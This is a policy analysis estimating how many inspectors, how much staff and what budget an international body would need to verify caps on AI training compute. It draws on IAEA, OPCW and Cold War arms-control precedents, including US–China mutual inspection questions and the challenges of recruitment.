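This caution has some historical support. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War, and the first agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other national surveillance. A small program at a few sites would also give companies time to learn whether inspectors can protect their secrets. It would cover much of the world's capacity with few visits, since a handful of companies own the largest clusters.

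One argument against waiting is that the stock of chips is growing so fast that every year without a registry and audits adds many that inspectors would later have to trace. Limiting visits to the largest clusters would also leave out the sites that are easiest to hide. Belfield accepts that the plan depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous clusters and would be much less attractive if algorithms improved sharply or distributed training became practical.

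The IAEA's early safeguards agreements are also a warning. Negotiators concentrated on declared facilities, partly because they expected intelligence agencies to find secret ones and thought few states could build a complete fuel cycle undetected. Iraq then ran a secret weapons program in buildings next to sites inspectors were visiting. The Additional Protocol closed that gap only for the states that accepted it, and dozens still have not.

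Baker proposes a system that starts out limited but has the legal power to expand. Inspectors might visit only the largest clusters at first, but they would already have the right to enter smaller or undeclared sites. This would keep most of the political advantage of Belfield's plan, though some governments would probably resist granting powers that the inspectorate did not yet intend to use.

### The United States and China

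The United States and China, which have most of the world's AI computing capacity, have never accepted full IAEA-style inspection. Under their voluntary offers, they choose which nuclear facilities the IAEA may consider for inspection, whereas most inspectors enforcing a compute cap would have to work in those two countries.

The United States has accepted intrusive inspection when the other country accepted it too. American inspectors lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, 95% of treaties between two states use the parties' own inspectors. An arrangement between the United States and China would therefore have better precedents than a global agency with full access to both. But other countries would have to trust the two to report honestly on each other.

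Mutual inspection would also put Chinese officials inside American data centers, and fear of Chinese espionage is one of Belfield's reasons for expecting an international AI agency to consist of US allies and exclude China. The Cold War powers dealt with similar fears in stages, allowing inspections of their intermediate-range missiles before inspections of the long-range missiles that mattered more to their security. AI inspections might likewise start by counting chips at a few commercial data centers, which inspectors can do without learning what the chips are running.

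## How many inspectors would a global compute body need?

A body policing a cap on training runs of 10^26 operations would need roughly 440 inspectors if it had instruments or trustworthy records to show what the chips were running. Without them, it would need more than 3,000, because inspectors would have to watch each site around the clock. These headcounts, like those in the tables below, are original calculations, not published figures. They are rough because they combine the IAEA's staffing ratios with estimates of the number of sites and the length of a visit.

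### Baker's 2023 estimate

The earliest detailed estimate of the workload appears to be an appendix to Baker's 2023 study of nuclear arms control. Baker compared the number of visits, items checked and economic disruption to see whether inspecting AI chips would be a much heavier burden than inspecting nuclear material.

The IAEA carried out 2,900 inspections in each of 2019 and 2020. Estimates at the time put the number of large data centers at 100 to 1,000, and fewer would have held the most advanced AI chips. Even with 1,000 sites, 2,900 inspections a year would allow nearly three visits to each. Baker added that if the number of sites grew too fast, governments could limit how many large AI data centers they authorized.

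Baker assumed a world with 2.5 billion AI chips, in which a serious violation would take between 10,000 and 100,000 of them for a year. To have a 90% chance of detecting it, inspectors would have to check 58,000 randomly chosen chips a year if the violation took 100,000 chips, or 580,000 if it took 10,000. The IAEA checks about 25,000 seals a year and, by Baker's rough estimate, 140,000 other items.

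Doubling the number of chips would double the checks. Baker argued that this would be affordable because the world economy would also have to grow to pay for so many chips, and that checks relative to world output would rise at most eightfold. But an inspectorate's budget does not grow automatically with the economy, as the IAEA's frozen budget shows.

Baker estimated that chip inspections would disrupt 0.006% of world output a year, compared with 0.002% for nuclear inspections. The nuclear figure assumes that nuclear power makes up 0.4% of world output and that each plant loses two days of production a year to inspections (0.4% × 2 ÷ 365). For chips, Baker assumed a violation would involve 10,000 chips, so inspectors would have to check about 0.023% of all chips (2.3 ÷ 10,000), whether the world had 600,000 or 600 billion. If each check put 100 chips out of use for a day, the loss would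 be 0.023% × 100 ÷ 365, or 0.006% of the year's computing.

Baker converted that into a share of world output by treating AI chips as the source of all output, which deliberately overstates the loss. If chips accounted for 1% of output, the loss would be about a thirtieth of the nuclear figure.

Baker's most important assumption is that devices on the chips do the monitoring. Inspectors would only confirm that the chips were where the operator declared them and that nobody had disabled the devices. Most chips in use today have no such devices. Baker also assumed that inspectors could check a chip factory's output without interrupting production, and warned that costs could otherwise be much higher.

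The appendix gives numbers of inspections and chips but not of inspectors. If one inspector could verify 1,000 chips a year, as Shavit assumes, Baker's range would require 58 to 580 inspectors. Today's stock of about 40 million H100-equivalents is a sixtieth of Baker's 2.5 billion, so the same checks would now need one to nine inspectors.

Nine people could not run a global inspectorate, because the 9,000 or so chips in the sample would be spread across hundreds of buildings in dozens of countries. A worldwide sample would also provide little information about any one site, so the loss of 1,000 chips from one data center would probably go unnoticed. The number of inspectors needed depends much more on how many sites they visit, and what they do there, than on the number of chips in the world.

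### What later proposals say about staffing

Since Baker, nobody seems to have produced an established estimate of headcount. Later work mostly describes what inspectors would do. The survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a finding that regular data center inspections face no technological hurdle, but it identifies scale as the main limitation because inspections take so much labor. IAPS takes a similar view of US export controls, recommending on-site inspections only where the risk is high. In June 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues listed professional staffing among the unresolved design questions for an AI treaty organization.

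The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues implies a large staff because it would at first give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips. It also calls for developing tamper-resistant devices, partly to reduce the number of inspections needed later.

### Scaling up from the IAEA's ratios

The simplest estimate applies the IAEA's ratio of inspectors to locations to the number of data centers. The IAEA regularly deploys 275 inspectors to cover about 1,300 locations, or about 4.7 locations per inspector. The table compares this staffing level with the treaty ceiling of 50 person-days a year for a power reactor, and with keeping two inspectors on duty at all times.

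| Effort at each site | 100 sites | 1,000 sites | 10,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA average (11 field days a year) | 21 | 212 | 2,100 |
| Reactor ceiling, if all 51 field days a year were spent inspecting | 98 | 980 | 9,800 |
| Reactor ceiling, at the IAEA's actual 25 inspection days a year | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Two inspectors on duty around the clock | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The two rows for the reactor ceiling differ because IAEA inspectors spend only about half of their time in the field on inspection. The higher figures are safer for planning, but they may be somewhat too high because the 25 days leave out design checks, which a data center inspection would include.

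The last row assumes that inspectors live nearby, so that five people can staff one post around the clock and ten can staff two.

The IAEA average is low mainly because inspectors visited fewer than half of the locations in 2019. Applying it to data centers would assume that most of them are as unimportant as a hospital with a few grams of nuclear material. That might be true of 10,000 sites, most of which would hold very few chips, but is unlikely to be true of the 100 largest.

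### Counting chips under different caps

A better estimate starts with how much work each site needs. A yearly visit to a site with 100,000 chips would take about 20 person-days if inspectors wanted a 90% chance of noticing that 1,000 chips were missing. Smaller sites would take less time. The next table assumes 8 person-days (two inspectors for four days) at sites with 2,600 to 25,700 H100-equivalents, 4 at sites with 260 to 2,600, and 2 at smaller sites.

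Under a cap of 10^24 operations, inspectors would have to look for losses of about 100 chips. Visits would grow to 63 person-days at a large site and 12 at a medium-sized one. Each inspector provides 25 inspection days a year.

| Cap | Sites (low, middle, high) | Person-days a year (middle) | Inspectors (low, middle, high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 150, 300, 500 | 6,000 | 120, 240, 400 |
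| 10^25 operations | 250, 800, 1,500 | 10,000 | 150, 400, 720 |
| 10^24 operations | 550, 2,200, 4,200 | 30,500 | 470, 1,220, 2,170 |
| Every holding above 16 H100-equivalents | 2,000, 9,000, 17,000 | 44,100 | 590, 1,760, 3,200 |

The middle estimate for a cap of 10^26 comes to 6,000 person-days, slightly less than the 6,665 that the IAEA spent on inspections worldwide in 2019. An inspectorate about the size of the IAEA's could therefore count the chips at every large AI site once a year.

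Lowering the cap to 10^24 multiplies the work by five, mainly because inspectors would have to check ten times as many chips at each of the 300 largest sites. Those sites would still take 62% of the inspectors' time (300 × 63 = 18,900 person-days). Accepting the looser standard at large and medium-sized sites would reduce the number of inspectors needed from 1,220 to 620.

Random visits would reduce the work at small sites. If inspectors visited one in ten of the sites below 2,600 H100-equivalents each year, a cap of 10^24 would require about 200 fewer inspectors, and the 16-chip limit about 700 fewer. But some operators might risk cheating if they had only a 10% chance of a visit each year.

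Moving chips into fewer buildings would reduce staffing needs more. If owners moved every holding above 16 H100-equivalents into the 300 largest sites, as the MIRI draft treaty could eventually require, the number of inspectors needed for routine visits would fall from 1,760 to about 760. The remaining visits would take somewhat longer because each site would hold more chips.

### When inspectors have to stay

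The headcounts above cover only counting chips, which is not enough to enforce a per-run cap. If chips kept secure activity logs, reading them would probably add very little work at a high cap, judging by Shavit's numbers. Without logs or similar instruments, the only options are to keep people at the site or switch the chips off.

Stationing two resident inspectors at each of 300 sites, as at American nuclear power plants, would take 600 people. Keeping two on duty at all hours at those sites would take 3,000. Doing the same at the 2,200 sites under a cap of 10^24 would take about 22,000, or 80 times as many as the IAEA regularly deploys. No government is likely to pay for that, or to admit that many foreign inspectors.

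Governments could station inspectors permanently at only the largest clusters. If the 50 largest sites had two inspectors on duty at all times and the other 250 had a yearly visit, the body would need about 700 inspectors (500 residents and 200 visitors). Each of the 250 sites could still complete a run of 10^26 operations between visits, in 90 days or less, so this arrangement makes sense only if meters or power company records can show whether a site has been running a single large job for weeks.

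It is simpler to check that chips are switched off. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a blog post by a self-described non-expert, suggests that if governments agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to close data centers and check compliance with inspectors and satellites. The data centers could reopen once verification tools were ready. Seals work better in a hall that is switched off because technicians have no reason to open the racks. The site's electricity meter would also show if anyone restarted the machines.

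If two inspectors spent two days at each closed site every three months, each site would take 16 person-days a year, and 300 sites would need about 190 inspectors. A shutdown would therefore need few inspectors but cost the industry a great deal. Spending more on inspectors or instruments would let more chips keep running.

### Suspected sites, chip factories and researchers

The body would also need people to look for undeclared data centers, which the figures so far don't cover. *Article X* of MIRI's draft treaty, on the website If Anyone Builds It, allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, although a majority of the Executive Council could change the number. The Council would have to approve each inspection. The host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, during which officials could watch the site and search the people and vehicles leaving it.

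If ten countries with large numbers of AI chips each received the maximum of 20 challenge inspections a year, there would be 200 in total, close to the IAEA's 183 complementary accesses in 2018. Each inspection would take 14 person-days, with 6 to keep two people at the exits for 24 hours and 8 for a team of four to work for two days. The 200 inspections would take 2,800 person-days, a year's work for about 110 inspectors.

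Like the ceilings in nuclear safeguards agreements, the limit of 20 restricts how many inspectors a country can receive, no matter how many leads they have. Under a cap of 10^24 operations, a hidden cluster could fit in an ordinary room, so 20 visits might be far too few for a country the size of the United States or China. Hiring more inspectors would not help unless the Council raised the limit.

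The body would also need more cleared inspectors than it sent on visits, because both the country under inspection and the country that requested the visit would have to approve each team member. China might reject an inspector whom the United States accepts.

New chips also have to come under control, which means monitoring the factories that make them. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the draft treaty, Scher (2025) speculatively estimated that about three factories in the world make all the logic dies, the parts of AI chips that do the calculations. Monitors at those factories could track everything that leaves.

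The best precedent is the missile factory at Votkinsk, where thirty Americans watched one gate. Thirty monitors at each of three chip factories would be 90 people. Covering 20 factories, which is near the upper end of Scher and Thiergart's estimates, would take 600. That is more than twice the number needed to visit every large data center once a year under a cap of 10^26.

Unlike a plain compute cap, a treaty that restricted research would add interviews with researchers to the inspectors' work. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research they want to prohibit. If pairs of inspectors interviewed 10,000 researchers for an hour each, once a year, the interviews would take 2,500 person-days, or the output of 100 inspectors.

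### Total staff and budget

The total for each cap is the sum of routine visits, challenge inspections and factory monitors. The IAEA's safeguards department has about 3.2 staff members and spends about €620,000 a year per regularly deployed inspector. The last two rows apply those ratios.

| | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine visits to declared sites | 240 | 400 | 1,220 |
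| Challenge inspections | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Monitors at three chip factories | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| All inspectors | 440 | 600 | 1,420 |
| All staff | 1,400 | 1,900 | 4,500 |
| Yearly budget | €270 million | €370 million | €880 million |

The budgets leave out startup costs. The IAEA has about €940,000 worth of cameras, detectors and other equipment for each regularly deployed inspector. At that rate, a body with 440 inspectors would need more than €400 million of equipment before it could work the way the IAEA does. Data center instruments might cost more at first, since engineers are still developing most of them.

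The yearly budget under a cap of 10^26, €270 million, would be more than one and a half times what the IAEA budgets for nuclear verification, but only about a tenth of the cost of the chips in one 100,000-chip data center. Those chips would have cost about $3.1 billion in 2025, based on Scher and colleagues' price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s.

National agencies work on a similar scale. The Bureau of Industry and Security enforces US export controls on AI chips and many other goods. According to IAPS, the Trump administration requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027, and even that would not fully close its resource gap.

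The ratio of 3.2 may be wrong for a compute body. A body that relied mainly on instruments would need more analysts and technicians for each inspector. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend such a design, based partly on the organization that monitors the ban on nuclear tests, whose network has 337 facilities. If most of the inspectors instead lived beside data centers and watched the doors, the ratio could be lower, though the total staff would still be larger.

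### Which input matters most

The estimate multiplies the number of sites by the length of a visit, so a 10% increase in either has the same effect. Some inputs are more uncertain than others. The table changes one input at a time, starting from 300 sites, 20 person-days per visit and 25 inspection days per inspector.

| Change | Inspectors for routine work |
|---|---|
| No change | 240 |
| Inspectors live near the sites and manage 100 inspection days a year | 60 |
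| 150 sites, or 500 sites | 120, or 400 |
| Checking a chip takes 1 minute, or 30 minutes, instead of 10 | 190, or 350 |
| Inspectors look for a loss of 100 chips instead of 1,000 | 760 |
| Inspectors check a sample of chips every month | 880 |
| The cap falls to 10^24 operations | 1,220 |
| Two inspectors stay on duty at every site | 3,000 |

Keeping inspectors constantly on site has the largest effect on the estimate, multiplying it by more than twelve. Whether governments need this depends on whether monitoring devices work, so money spent developing the devices could reduce the number of inspectors far more than money spent on faster ways to count chips. The level of the cap has the next largest effect. Negotiators can choose both the cap and how small a loss inspectors should be able to detect. Requiring them to detect smaller losses would triple the number of inspectors without adding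 any sites.

Nobody has measured how long it takes to check one chip, but the time has little effect on the number of inspectors needed. If each check took half an hour instead of ten minutes, the body would need about 110 more inspectors, because they spend most of a visit checking the building, counting racks and reading records.

The best way to reduce the number of inspectors needed is to station them closer to the data centers. Most large AI data centers are in the United States, so inspectors based at a regional office there could drive to many sites and go home at night. If each did 100 inspection days a year, 60 inspectors could do the work of 240. The host government would have to grant them long-term visas and accept them as permanent residents, which it might find harder than admitting them for short visits.

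The number of sites is also uncertain, but this should be the easiest uncertainty to reduce. On November 27, 2026, the US Energy Information Administration proposed a yearly survey of data centers that draw at least a megawatt, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). A megawatt supplies roughly 1,000 H100s. The survey would have 1,400 filers, though some might run several data centers, and many of the sites would have no AI chips. It would still give inspectors a much better starting list than satellite images and press reports.

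AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026), which draws on Epoch AI's data, listed 76 large AI sites in operation and 20 under construction on November 18. Leaving those 20 off the first year's list would cut about 16 posts, but inspectors would do better to visit during construction, when they can see inside the walls and agree where to put cameras.

### Comparison with other inspectorates

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which polices the chemical weapons ban, has about 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The IAEA has 275. A compute body with 440 would have more inspectors than both combined, even though it would have far fewer sites on its list than the IAEA.

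Part of the reason is that the estimate assumes every large data center gets a full visit each year, while the IAEA skips many of its locations. If inspectors visited half of the 300 sites each year, chosen at random, 120 inspectors could do the routine work, about as many as the chemical weapons body has. A 50% chance of a visit each year is probably enough to deter companies with reputations to protect, but it may not deter a government that wants to cheat.

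Andersson Sundén and colleagues favor a new organization over giving the IAEA extra work. They would model it on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), partly because the OPCW is used to dealing with industry. Its small staff suggests that an inspectorate can be useful without visiting every site. But the banned substances it monitors have changed little since the 1990s, whereas a cluster of AI chips can double in size in a few weeks.

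Votkinsk is a better guide to staffing a constant presence. The team at the plant there had 30 people, three times the ten that shift arithmetic gives for keeping two inspectors on duty. A team living in a remote foreign town also needs supervisors, translators and people to maintain its equipment. If every resident team had to be that large, 50 data centers would need 1,500 people instead of 500. Teams at data centers near big cities should need less support.

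The Votkinsk inspectors also came from the other party to the treaty, and a similar arrangement for AI would be very uneven. If the United States has 160 to 225 of the 300 largest sites and China has 25 to 45, China would need 130 to 180 inspectors to visit every American site once a year, while the United States would need only 20 to 36 to visit every Chinese site. The United States would therefore have to admit several times as many foreign inspectors as China. The two countries could agree on equal quotas instead, but inspectors would then see a much smaller share of the American sites than of the Chinese ones. Neither arrangement would cover the remaining 30 to 115 sites in other countries.

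### Recruiting and keeping inspectors

At the IAEA's pace of 11 to 25 recruits a year, a new body would take 8 to 18 years to hire 200 inspectors and 18 to 40 years to hire 440. To train 440 within a year, it would have to run twenty classes of 11 at once and another twenty classes six months later.

Countries could lend inspectors in the meantime. National regulators already have people who know how to check inventories and seals, and former IAEA inspectors could train them. Governments might also let private firms do some of the work. IAPS suggests that US officials could accredit independent auditors to check exported chips, though no such system exists yet. An international version would have to stop operators from choosing lenient auditors, and two rival governments might not both accept it if all the auditors came from one of them.

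Inspectors could save travel and labor by directing video tours of data centers from abroad. IAPS warns that operators could stage the tours or fake the video with AI. Video therefore suits the thousands of small sites better than the largest ones, and inspectors would still have to visit a random sample.

An inspectorate also has to replace the people who leave. The chemical weapons body limits staff to seven years of service, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame this rule for a brain drain. With the same limit, an inspectorate of 440 would lose about 63 people a year. Hiring 25 a year could sustain at most 175 inspectors, because after seven years departures would match new hires. A compute body would do better without a fixed limit, although it would still lose people to better-paid jobs.

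Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors, who earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, have few better-paid jobs open to them in the private sector. An AI inspector with a senior engineer's skills could earn $500,000 to $3 million at an AI company.

The size of this problem depends on how many inspectors need an AI engineer's skills. Counting racks, reading serial numbers, checking seals and following shipping records do not require knowing how to train a model. A data center technician could probably learn the job in the six months the IAEA takes to train a nuclear inspector, and might accept the IAEA's pay.

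Engineering skills matter more for building the instruments. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya appeals for network engineers, cryptographers, hackers and experts in silicon photonics (sending data by light on a chip), and says one person with the right skills can make a difference. These people could work in laboratories or for contractors, outside the inspectorate's pay scale.

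Specialists would still have to decide whether a job log is genuine or whether several small jobs are really one large run. They would do most of this at headquarters, where a few people can review records from many sites. If a tenth of the 440 inspectors were specialists paid $500,000 a year, their salaries would total $22 million, less than a tenth of the budget. At $3 million each, the total would be $132 million, about two-fifths of the budget, and few governments would accept such salaries in an international organization.

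Some agreements would need many more specialists. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends an international deal in which all AI research is open to inspection and dozens of companies can reach the frontier. Inspectors would have to read research at each of those companies, which a technician trained to check serial numbers could not do. The need for specialists therefore depends more on what the agreement covers than on the number of chips.

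AI systems might do part of the specialists' job. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart discuss an AI system, trusted by all sides, that would examine secret material and report only whether it complies with the rules. Such a system could read far more logs than a human team. But the companies best able to build it are the ones the inspectorate would be checking, and the United States and China would each need to be sure the other had not tampered with it.
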